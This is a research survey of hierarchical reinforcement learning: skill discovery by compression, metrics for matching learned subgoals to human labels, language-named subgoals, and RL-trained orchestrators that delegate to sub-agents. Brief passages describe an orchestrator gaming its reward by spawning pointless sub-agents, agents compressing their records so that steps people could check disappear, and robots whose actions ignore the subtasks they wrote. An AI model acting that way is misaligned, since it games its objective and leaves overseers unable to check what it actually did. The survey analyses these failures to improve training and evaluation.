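Suppose an agent fetches three objects in each demonstration, and each object is equally likely to be any of ten kinds. Fetching an object takes five actions, and the five possible actions are equally common.

| Division | Skills per demonstration | Bits per skill | Total bits |
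|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per action | 15 | 2.3 | 34.8 |
| One skill per kind of object | 3 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| One skill per whole sequence | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Short descriptions can make new tasks easier to learn, as in Solway and colleagues' theory. An agent with ten fetching skills has 1,000 sequences of three skills to try, compared with about 30 billion sequences of 15 actions. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) derives the same objective from a bound on how skills change the difficulty of learning.

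The last two rows tie because the objective counts the bits needed to name the skills in a demonstration, but not those needed to describe the skills themselves. One skill per sequence requires 1,000 skills instead of ten. LOVE rules this out by capping the number of skills, as does *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), which uses a related compression term. As in the four-rooms grid, there must also be several goals, or the shortest description would be a single skill.

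Jiang and colleagues tested LOVE on 2,000 demonstrations in a grid game similar to Kipf and colleagues'. They compared its boundaries with the points where the agent finished picking up one object and set off for the next. LOVE found 94% of these points, and 90% of the boundaries it placed were correct. DDO found all of them by placing a boundary after every action, so only 19% of its boundaries were correct.

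DDO stopped using single-action skills when skills were required to last at least three steps, a requirement LOVE also had during training. DDO's skills then moved towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places. Even so, they helped an agent learn new three-object tasks about as well as LOVE's did. LOVE was much better on five-object tasks, and was the only method to succeed when the reward came only at the end.

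The shortest description can still divide a task differently than a person would. If the agent always fetched iron straight after wood, a single skill for both would shorten the description, though most people would count two steps. The method in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) may help here. It cuts recordings into short skills and then compresses the sequence into a grammar, which can represent both a common combination and its parts, at different levels.

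Jiang and colleagues' test data include a mismatch in the other direction. They made sequences from yellow, blue, green and purple patterns, with purple replacing yellow whenever the previous pattern was blue or yellow. A person would probably see four patterns. The best code has three skills, because one skill can cover both yellow and purple, with the previous pattern determining which appears.

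Compression can also favor leaving out information. In rare cases, LOVE produced a code shorter than the theoretical minimum by reproducing the data imperfectly. *SkillZip* (2026), which shortens written instructions for AI agents, guards against similar losses by prohibiting merges of identical-looking clauses that apply under incompatible conditions, and deletion of a rule just because it appears only once.

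### The cost of labels and of mistakes

Policy sketches need little labelling when people write one for each task. The ten sketches in the crafting game contain 32 symbols in all, however many times the agent practises. TACO needs a sketch for each demonstration, so 1,200 four-digit PINs require 4,800 symbols. Marking exactly when each demonstration switches from one digit to the next would add 3,600 timestamps. Programs produced TACO's demonstrations, so these counts give only a rough idea of how much work a person would save.

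Methods without labels also have drawbacks. Fox and colleagues chose the number of options by checking how well agents performed with them, while a later version, *DDCO* (2017), uses cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues point out that it can be hard to say how many skills a demonstration contains without already knowing what the skills are. If people don't name the parts before training, someone has to watch the learned skills and name them afterwards, and may mistake a location for an object.

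The experiments with TACO and policy sketches used correct sketches, but the training rules suggest how mistakes would affect learning. If someone wrote "get grass, use toolshed" for making a plank, the "get grass" sub-policy would have to fetch wood for planks and grass for rope without any input identifying the task. It might learn to collect both, or fail at one of the tasks. In TACO, every symbol must cover at least one time step, so a symbol for something that never happened would be assigned actions that belong to neighbouring symbols. If a person wrote "get grass" for wood in every sketch, the agent would perform just as well, so the wrong name could not be detected from the reward.

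A sketch that is too coarse loses the benefit of sharing policies between tasks. If each task's sketch were a single symbol of its own, such as "make plank", the agent would have a separate policy for each task. In the crafting game, agents like that completed 44% of tasks, compared with 89% for agents with full sketches.

A sketch can also be readable and achievable but inefficient. In the maze, each sketch gives a route that reaches the goal, but a shorter one may exist. An agent that follows the sketch would then take the longer route, as a person reading it would expect.

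## How to measure whether learned subgoals match the structure people see

Subgoals that a method learns on its own may not match anything a person would recognise. Researchers can check by comparing the subgoals with labelled recordings, asking people to predict behaviour from them, changing a subgoal and observing the effect, or reusing them on a new task. A set of subgoals can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

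### Twelve steps, three subtasks

Suppose a run lasts 12 steps, and a person has labelled the first four "get wood", the next four "get stone" and the last four "make pickaxe". The simplest way to compare an agent's options with these labels is *purity*. For each option, we find its most common label, count the steps with that label, and divide the total by the length of the run:

purity = (1/N) Σ_k max_j |ω_k ∩ c_j|

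Here ω_k is the set of steps under option k, and c_j is the set of steps with label j. If one option runs throughout, its most common label covers four of the 12 steps, so purity is 0.33. If the agent uses a new option at every step, each option contains only one label, so purity is 1. Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering* warns that purity is easy to raise by using many small groups.

*Boundary F1* looks only at where the options change. It combines precision P, the share of learned boundaries that are correct, with recall R, the share of true boundaries that the method found:

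F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that switches at every step has 11 boundaries, which include both true ones. Its precision is 2/11 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.31.

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much an option reveals about the label:

NMI = I(Ω; C) / ( [H(Ω) + H(C)] / 2 )

I is the mutual information between the options Ω and the labels C, and H is entropy. The table compares these measures on the 12-step run. The adjusted column shows mutual information corrected for chance. In the last column, boundaries that are one step off count as matches.

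| Learned division | Purity | NMI | Adjusted | F1, exact | F1, within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option throughout | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New option at every step | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New option every two steps | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Three options, one boundary a step late | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Most people would choose the last division, but constant switching, the most degenerate division, scores highest on purity. The last division also has a lower exact F1 than one that cuts every subtask in half. Allowing an error of one step corrects the F1 ranking, provided that each true boundary can be matched only once. If several learned boundaries could match the same true one, constant switching would score 0.71.

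*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes normalized mutual information (NMI) as favouring divisions with more groups, although according to the earlier Stanford text, dividing by the entropies fixes mutual information's preference for many small groups. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) tested algorithms that find communities in networks and found that the bias affected which one looked best.

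*FastAMI* (2023) explains the adjustment used in the table, which subtracts the mutual information expected if the same options were shuffled among the steps. When every step has its own option, shuffling doesn't change the mutual information, so the adjusted score is zero. When researchers compare several methods against one fixed set of labels, the adjusted score still tends to favour methods that produce more groups.

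### The same name in every run

A method can divide every run at perfect boundaries and still produce options that are impossible to name. For example, if option 2 gets wood in one run and makes a pickaxe in the next, no single name fits it.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* matches learned skills to labels both separately for each episode and once for the whole dataset. On Minecraft recordings with 44 labels, the paper's method, HiSD, had a segment F1 of 55% with per-episode matching but only 18% with a single matching. This F1 counts a segment as correct if it overlaps a true one by more than half. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from letting the same skill match different labels in different episodes.

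The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the same recordings, with separate matchings, an earlier method called OMPN labelled 54% of frames correctly and HiSD labelled 38%. But a method can get many frames right by recognising only the longest activities. *Mean intersection over union* reduces this effect by scoring each skill separately and averaging the scores. Each skill's score is the number of frames that the learned and true segments share, divided by the number of frames in either. HiSD scored 49% on this measure and OMPN 21%.

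### Scores from simple baselines

Two boundaries placed at random in the 12-step run give an average purity of 0.72 and an average exact F1 of 0.18. Allowing an error of one step raises the average F1 to 0.49, so a learned method that scored 0.5 with this tolerance would barely beat random placement.

The subtasks in this example all last four steps, so cutting the run into three equal pieces gives a perfect score on every measure. Subtasks in real recordings vary in length, but researchers should still try equal cuts to see how much of a score comes from knowing roughly how long a subtask lasts.

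Another baseline is to train a flat agent and divide its behaviour into segments afterwards. Kipf and colleagues did something similar in their test with a simulated arm that touched three spheres. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrations without dividing them into parts, then placed a boundary wherever the network gave the next action a low probability. This gave an exact F1 of 39%, against 74% for their own method, so about half of that score could be reached without learning any parts. The same check would suit option-critic or FeUdal Networks. If people find the segments of a flat agent's run just as easy to name, the hierarchy isn't the reason the learned subgoals are easy to name.

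Results also need several training seeds because scores can vary widely between runs. In one of HiSD's comparisons, on the task of making a stone pickaxe, Kipf and colleagues' method averaged 45% overlap over five runs, with a margin of error of 18 points. The HiSD paper averages its scores over five runs but shows hierarchies only from each method's best run, so those from a typical run may look worse.

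### Asking people to predict

Agreement with labels is an indirect measure of whether people understand the subgoals. A more direct test is to give people information about an agent and ask them to predict what it will do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), 147 people studied a sample of an agent's actions, then predicted its actions in states they had not seen. The researchers could check every prediction, and participants could earn a bonus based on their performance.

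An easy question can hide most of the difference between explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten runs of an agent and then had to pick out its behaviour from a new starting place. They were right 4% of the time after watching random examples, 15% after examples of critical moments, and 36% after examples of what the agent would do in states off its usual path. Each group had only ten people. On the easier question of whether the agent would succeed or fail, accuracy was between 63% and 69% in all three groups.

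In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. The agents were trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants chose from these four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

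| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The forecast's advantage over guessing came mostly from one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative predicted rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easy they found the task did not correlate with accuracy. When the explanations were sentences about the next action, more confident participants were right less often.

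This is a problem for studies that ask people whether they understand. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) is more directly about subgoals. Its participants saw the agent's full path, a subgoal chosen by an algorithm, or a random state from the path, then rated whether they could predict the route. The random state is a good baseline, and people rated the subgoals highly as explanations. But people can feel able to predict a route and still get it wrong.

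*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) measured how people acted on a system's advice while playing two games. The system sometimes gave poor recommendations. Participants who received explanations based on subgoals avoided more of the bad advice than those who received explanations based on causal links or no explanation. The subgoal group also performed best when the advice was reliable. Good subgoals can therefore help people oversee a system by checking its advice.

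None of these experiments tested options or subgoals that a hierarchical agent had discovered. A suitable test would have one group of people name the options after watching some runs, and a second group use only those names to predict other runs. Shuffling the names among the options would provide a baseline. If the second group did equally well with shuffled names, the names would carry no information about the options.

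### How rarely researchers ask

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that only 55 of 238 papers in the field, or 23%, tested their method in a user study. The survey lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, and 12 of them focus on interpretability.

The figure is far lower for explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 253 that mentioned terms such as "human studies" or "user experiments". Of these, 128 included a human evaluation, or 0.7% of all the papers searched. The search may have missed studies that used other terms, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but only a share many times higher would change the conclusion.

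Some studies simulate human feedback instead of collecting it from people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes a method in which a person watches short clips of a robot's behaviour and labels each one with a category, such as running, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict the labels, and the agent receives reward for skills that fit the relevant categories. This method could produce skills that people recognise, but a program supplied the labels in the experiments, so the results don't show whether real people would label the clips consistently or recognise the finished skills.

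### Changing the subgoal

Even if people predict an agent's behaviour correctly from a subgoal, it takes an intervention to show whether the subgoal affects that behaviour.

Researchers can hold a subgoal constant for a long stretch, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did in Seaquest, or swap it for another. A good way to test a swap is to restart the agent many times from the same saved state, change only the subgoal, and record where the agent goes.

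Researchers can also remove part of the hierarchy, as Liu and Jing did when they forced options to stop after every move. In one of Hyun and colleagues' runs of the Atari game Breakout, a single option was in control 99.3% of the time, so deleting the other three would have had little effect. But if deleting an option changes nothing, that doesn't necessarily mean the agent rarely used it. The agent may constantly use two options that are nearly identical, so that either can replace the other.

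A drop in the score can also be misleading. A worker that receives a random subgoal may fail because its training included no similar subgoals. Using subgoals that the manager sends in similar states instead reduces this risk.

### Reuse on new tasks

If a part is a real unit of behaviour, it should be useful in more than one task. The HiSD paper turned its discovered skills into options and trained an agent to make a wooden pickaxe. With the learned hierarchy, the agent came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps. An agent with the same skills but no hierarchy above them did worse, and one with only single actions failed. However, the skills were discovered in a stone-pickaxe task that includes making a wooden pickaxe, so the new task was not very different.

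*Going Beyond State-Reaching* makes a more controlled comparison between subgoals that depend on only a few features of the image and subgoals discovered in the same way but defined by the whole image. The agent performed better with the first kind, and it achieved the same subgoal in visibly different situations. This suggests that ignoring irrelevant details helps with reuse, and it should also make a subgoal easier to describe.

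But useful sub-policies can still have misleading names. Kipf and colleagues gave their learned sub-policies to a new agent that had to pick up objects in a set order, with a single reward at the end. Of the agents they tested, only this one learned the task, even though its codes mostly stood for locations rather than object types.

### Whose division counts

All the agreement scores assume that the labels are right. The HiSD paper says that its "ground truth" labels are not universal truths. A program produced them from changes in the player's inventory and records of interactions. The researchers labelled the same Minecraft recordings with either 44 skills or 14 broader ones. HiSD's segment F1, with a single matching for the whole dataset, was 18% with the detailed labels and 53% with the broad ones. (The method was also told the maximum number of skills, so its own divisions may have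 changed as well.)

Researchers' own labels divide behavior differently. Walking is labeled as a separate skill in Minecraft, but in the simpler game Craftax it is labeled as part of whatever the agent does next. Kipf and colleagues had a related problem with an agent that had to visit objects. It sometimes walked over one object by accident on the way to another, which made it unclear where one visit ended.

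The Stanford text recommends labels from human judges who agree well with one another. Their agreement also shows what score a method can reasonably reach. Suppose a second person divides the 12-step run into only two parts, "gather materials" and "make pickaxe". This division scores 0.67 on both purity and boundary F1 against the first person's labels. A learned division with the same scores would match the first person's labels as well as the second person's division does.

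Tomov and colleagues found that people's choices of subgoal depend on the tasks they have practised, and Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what counts as good structure. A single set of labels can't settle what good structure is. Scoring against those labels would also penalise useful skills that nobody has named yet, such as Cannon and Şimşek's skill of moving away from the starting cell in any sensible direction. A prediction test would avoid this problem because people could name the skill after watching it.

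## Subgoals named in language and subgoals latent in pretrained models

Many decompositions of a task can earn the same reward, so something else has to favour the ones people recognise. People can do this with sketches, labels or hand-written rewards, but pretraining might do it with less human effort. Before a language model receives any reward, it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which already describes the world in terms of doorways, cups and errands.

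### How pretraining could break the tie

Suppose the manager in the four-rooms grid has to write its subgoals in English. "Go to the north doorway" takes five words. Describing a subgoal made up of nine cells scattered over four rooms takes a list of coordinates, and people rarely write such lists. A language model would therefore propose the doorway far more often, even before training on the maze.

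Reinforcement learning can preserve this preference. Researchers who train language models often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

E[R(d)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here d is a decomposition that the manager writes, R(d) is its return, π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

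π(d) ∝ π₀(d) · e^{R(d)/β}

If two decompositions earn the same return, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative probability is unchanged from pretraining. A doorway that was 1,000 times as likely as the scattered cells remains 1,000 times as likely. This is the best case for pretraining, because the reward still favors good plans, and among plans with equal return, those described in ordinary phrases remain more likely.

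A small gain in return can outweigh this preference, though. With β = 0.01, an extra return of 0.07 multiplies a decomposition's relative probability by e⁷, or about 1,100, which would put the scattered cells slightly ahead. The formula also covers only the words the manager writes, not what the worker does with them.

### Instructions as goals

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether language makes a good goal space. Its agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated scene. The worker receives an instruction g, such as to move a red ball in front of a blue cube, and a program Ψ(s, g) returns 1 if state s satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The worker earns a reward only when its action changes Ψ from 0 to 1. Every subgoal therefore has a name and an exact test for success, and many arrangements of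 the objects can pass that test.

Early in training, the worker rarely satisfies its instruction, so Jiang and colleagues relabel its attempts. Suppose the worker was told to move the red ball but instead pushed a cyan ball behind a green sphere. A program lists statements that are true of the new scene, and the agent stores the attempt as a success, with one of those statements as the instruction. This relabelling was critical for good performance.

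The researchers then replaced the sentences with other encodings. When each instruction was an arbitrary number, the worker did at least as well as with language for a small set of instructions. It did much worse as paraphrases expanded the set from 600 to more than 10,000. With an encoding that ignored word order, the worker levelled off at about eight completed instructions per episode.

The most informative comparison used a compressed code from which a network could reconstruct every sentence perfectly. The table shows how many instructions the worker completed in 100 steps. In the last column, every test instruction had "red" in its first half, while no training instruction did.

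| Form of the goal | New instructions of a familiar kind | New instructions with "red" in an unfamiliar place |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 8.1 |
| Compressed code | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Random actions | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The code contained the same information as the sentence, so the advantage of language came from its structure. A worker that has learned "red" in one part of a sentence can partly reuse what it learned when the word appears in another part.

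The full agent, which used sentences as subgoals, solved three arrangement tasks on which HIRO and option-critic learned nothing useful. But its manager chose from a list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied version, and issued a new one every five steps. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction set gave the agent a lot of structure in advance. The network that read the instructions was not pretrained, so these results support using language for subgoals but do not test the claim about pretraining.

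### Turning descriptions into skills

A language model can turn a person's description of a skill into a reward. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) did this for five skills in NetHack. The Discoverer explores a level and survives fights, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

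For each skill, a language model compared pairs of game situations and picked the one that better fitted the description. The researchers then trained a reward function r to predict these choices:

P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = e^{r(s₁)} / (e^{r(s₁)} + e^{r(s₂)})

For example, if the two situations have rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance of preferring the first is 73%. A larger language model wrote code that determines when each skill may start, when it must stop, and how the skills alternate during training. Reinforcement learning then trained each skill on its own reward.

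The language model carries out a new task without further training by writing a short program that chooses among the finished skills. The table compares its success rates with those of agents trained separately for each task.

| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Trained on a reward from a language model | Trained on the task's reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% |
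| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Success suggests that the descriptions predict behaviour well enough to plan with, as it did when Andreas and colleagues gave their agent new sketches. The failures are harder to interpret because either the program or a skill could have caused them.

The agent needed more than named skills to learn them. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most failed to maximise their own rewards. The Merchant, for instance, can't practise trading until another skill has brought the agent to a shop. Training all five within the same episode solved this, and the agent learned the basic skills first.

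People also still chose the parts; the language model did not discover them. For Henaff and colleagues' NetHack agent, people wrote formulas that rewarded score and health. Here they wrote five descriptions, and the language model turned each one into a reward.

### Compiling mastered goals

The HERAKLES agent adds to its own list of skills as it learns. At first, its language-model manager can rely only on single actions. A separate network, C(o, g), estimates the probability that the worker will achieve goal g from observation o. At each choice, a goal is available to the manager with probability max(C(o, g), ε), where ε keeps unmastered goals occasionally available. The manager then samples from the available goals in proportion to the probability the language model assigns to each goal's description. Pretraining therefore directly influences which achievable subgoal the agent tries.

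When the agent succeeds at a goal such as making a wooden pickaxe, the worker trains on the whole sequence of actions, labelled with the goal's name, and on each part of the sequence, labelled with the name of its subgoal. Carta and colleagues call this compilation. Eventually the worker can make the pickaxe after a single call from the manager, which can then use that call as a step towards a harder goal.

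The agent could reuse its skills for goals it had never trained on. It collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, compared with 92% for one piece, and made a wooden sword in 40%, compared with 47% for the pickaxe. A language-model agent limited to single actions made the pickaxe in 75% of attempts but almost never made the sword.

Because the manager mostly chooses goals that the worker can achieve, its subgoals should be more reliable than HIRO's distant targets. But compilation removes detail that a person could have checked. A record that once listed collecting wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe may shrink to the last entry. The agent has an incentive to shorten the record, because each of the manager's decisions incurs a penalty similar to a deliberation cost.

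### Free text under reward

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model to write three things at each turn: whether to keep or switch the subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. The manager has no list of subgoals to choose from. Nobody labels the subgoals, and the agent learns from the outcome of the task.

In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.8% for the best method without a hierarchy. It switched subgoals more often early in training, then learned to keep each one for several turns. Peng and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome can produce meaningful subgoals without collapse.

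Option collapse can still occur when every subgoal is written in words. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran HiPER with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training, 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn.

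HiPER's training rule helps explain this. The agent learns to switch when a new subgoal has a higher estimated value than the current one, which is essentially the comparison in option-critic's termination gradient. The rule does not depend on how long the current subgoal has lasted. Pretraining can make some phrases more likely than others without determining how long the agent keeps them as subgoals.

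Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for dropping a subgoal after one turn and for keeping one after eight or more. The share of turns with a premature switch fell to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. Success rose from 83% to 91% in ALFWorld and from 61% to 69% in WebShop. Quadrupling the penalty cut premature switches in ALFWorld to 2% of turns but lowered success to 88%.

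The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Peng and colleagues used larger models, and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set to zero two of HiPER's own penalties related to keeping subgoals. Larger models may start with a stronger tendency to stay with a subgoal. Testing this would require changing only the model's size and measuring how long subgoals last.

### Subgoals inside a model of behaviour

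A pretrained model may also represent subgoals that it never writes down. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for such subgoals in models trained from scratch on recorded behaviour instead of text. In the recordings, expert agents visit coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. The agent moves around a small grid in one environment and controls the joints of a simulated ant in the other. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no rewards, goals or labels.

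The base model learns to predict the expert's next action and, with a separate weight, the next observation. Inferring where the expert is heading can improve its predictions. In the grid, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Even the best possible classifier would make some mistakes, because an expert's first moves often fit several destinations.

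Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to steer the model. Its *residual stream* is a list of numbers, e, that each layer reads and adds to. They trained a matrix U for each labelled subgoal and inserted it partway through the network, changing e to e + Ue. Switching these matrices on in the right order let the model complete longer tasks with new sequences of subgoals. Inserting them near the middle of the network worked best.

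The next step removed the labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, produces a code z that determines the matrix U. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace:

z_t = β_t · z̃_t + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1}

At β = 0 the old code stays, and at β = 1 the new one replaces it. The metacontroller is trained to improve the base model's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty, weighted by α, on the information in its proposed codes. During training, it can use the whole recording to propose codes, since a destination may become clear only later. The switch uses only the past, so it can operate when the future is unknown.

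The training objective did not explicitly reward rare switching, yet β ended up close to 0 or 1. In sample runs from both environments, the switches coincided with changes in the expert's true subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the division as essentially perfect. Their evidence is plots of individual runs and, when they varied α, their own judgement of whether the switches lined up with the subgoal changes. A boundary score over many runs would make their method easier to compare with others, such as CompILE, by Kipf and colleagues.

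The result depended on freezing the base model. With its parameters fixed, the switches matched the subgoals over a range of values of α. When both networks trained together, most values of α led to a single switch at the beginning, so one code covered the whole run. For the ant, joint training failed to preserve the division even though it started from the pretrained parameters.

A likely explanation is that the frozen model already has a different behaviour for each destination, and the metacontroller can help most by indicating which one applies. If the base model can also change, it can learn to produce a whole journey from one code. This complicates the case for pretraining, because reinforcement learning usually changes the language model's parameters.

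The codes also helped with new tasks. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained an agent to choose codes instead of single actions, it learned longer tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The jointly trained version and CompILE earned almost no reward. Ordinary fine-tuning of the base model also failed, because the base model had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding by random sampling.

It is less certain that each code has a reliable name. The researchers took codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour and inserted them in new situations. When they inserted a "go to blue" code at step 30, the ant reached its goal 36% of the time, compared with 23% without it. In another test, the ant had to visit two colours in an order that never occurred in training, and the code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore affect behaviour, but someone relying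 on the name "go to blue" would be wrong more often than right. The researchers attribute part of this unreliability to noise in how they sampled the codes.

The division into subgoals was also present in the data, because the experts pursued one coloured target after another. The metacontroller worked better when its demonstrations were close to optimal, although the base model could learn from noisier ones. Human text is much less orderly, and long documents may be only a weak guide to dividing up work.

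### Supplied words and familiar worlds

In several of these systems, a person can name the subgoals because people wrote the names. Jiang and colleagues supplied a list of instructions, Klissarov and colleagues described five skills, and HERAKLES receives its goals from outside. The manager in *Select-to-Act* (2026) also chooses at fixed intervals from a given set of instructions. These agents discover when to use a subgoal, and sometimes how to achieve it, but not what the possible subgoals are.

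HiPER is a better test because its manager writes subgoals freely, but the description of an ALFWorld task, such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, is already almost a list of subgoals. NetHack and Minecraft, which Crafter resembles, have extensive written guides, so a language model that proposes a sensible sequence of subgoals in NetHack or Crafter may be recalling one it has read. Researchers could check by giving the model a game with unfamiliar rules and invented names for the objects. If its subgoals were much less sensible in that game, familiarity would explain much of the earlier success.

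### When the worker ignores the words

A subgoal can be well named and sensible without affecting what the worker does. Robots provide the clearest evidence, because many now run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one such model, π0.5, that first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates movements for it. A person can read and correct the subtask, but according to the survey, the system also needs feedback to detect when its actions don't match its words.

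*Do What You Say* (2025) explains how such mismatches can arise. Standard training teaches a robot to imitate recorded plans and movements but doesn't directly reward it for following the plan it has just written. At worst, the robot pursues a different subgoal from the one it wrote.

Some robots barely need the text. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with meaningless characters, and the robot made almost the same movements. These are real cases of the problem in the four-rooms example, where a worker walks to N whatever the message.

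This problem can go unnoticed when the instruction matches the image. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when each came with its usual image. When *LA4VLA* substituted another image of the same scene, one measure of the difference fell from 0.55 to 0.05, which means the images had caused much of the difference that seemed to come from the words.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that models can ignore instructions because robot recordings usually have only one per episode. The instruction may serve only to identify the task, so the model doesn't need it if the scene already does that. Jiang and colleagues' worker had to carry out many different instructions with the same objects, so it could not infer its task from the scene alone. Training robots on similarly varied instructions should make models rely more on the words, and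 researchers could test this by changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed.

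## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to delegate

A sub-agent is a lot like an option, and *LAGO* (2026) defines it in those terms. It has an internal policy, which is a language model using tools, and a termination condition, which ends the run when the subtask is finished, has failed or has used up its budget. *LAGO* adds a written specification of the goal and a verifier that checks the result, neither of which option-critic had.

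Giving a language model a tool for starting sub-agents is not enough to make it delegate well. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, found that the tool alone raised a small model's average success by only 3 to 4 percentage points in two test environments. Reinforcement learning then raised the delegating model's average success from 26% to 69% in one environment and from 17% to 52% in the other. What such training teaches depends on which instances of the model learn and what they are rewarded for.

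### An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model K2.5 as an orchestrator. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator has tools for creating sub-agents and assigning them tasks, and the sub-agents can work at the same time. Training updates only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training.

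Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Training both levels together is unstable, and the final answer doesn't reliably show which instance should change, because a sub-agent can do bad work when the answer is correct, or good work when it is wrong. With frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator can treat their reports like any other observation. Freezing them also avoids a problem in HIRO, where the worker's response to the same command keeps changing. Other researchers do train both levels. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), for example, whether a sub-agent shares in the team's reward depends on how useful its report is judged to be.

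The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures success on the whole task. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, to prevent *serial collapse*, in which it does all the work itself even when it could delegate. This failure is common, according to the announcement on Kimi's website. But rewarding the use of sub-agents can encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many of them without dividing the task usefully. The middle term therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduces the weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training.

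Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. An ordinary limit on the total number of steps would give the orchestrator no credit for work done in parallel. The limit instead applies to *critical steps*:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. If it splits the same work more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the stage counts as 19.

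The measure favours pieces of equal length, even if they aren't sensible pieces. If the sub-agents were reading a book with chapters of 10, 12 and 30 pages, most people would assign one chapter to each, but splitting the pages evenly across chapter boundaries would give the lowest value. Extra sub-agents also don't raise the value as long as they aren't the slowest. Fifty more that each finished within 18 steps would leave it at 19, even if their work were pointless.

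The training tasks also encourage delegation. Some require information from many independent sources, and others involve long documents or large batches of downloads. A single agent would struggle to finish them within the limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel.

During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On tasks that required a wide search, the orchestrator reached an F1 of 79.0% for the individual items it had to find, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results show that delegating helped, but they give little evidence of whether a person would have chosen the same subtasks. Once the two extra reward terms have faded to zero, every division of the task that yields a correct answer within the step limit earns the same reward.

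*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 works and calls K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce the training.

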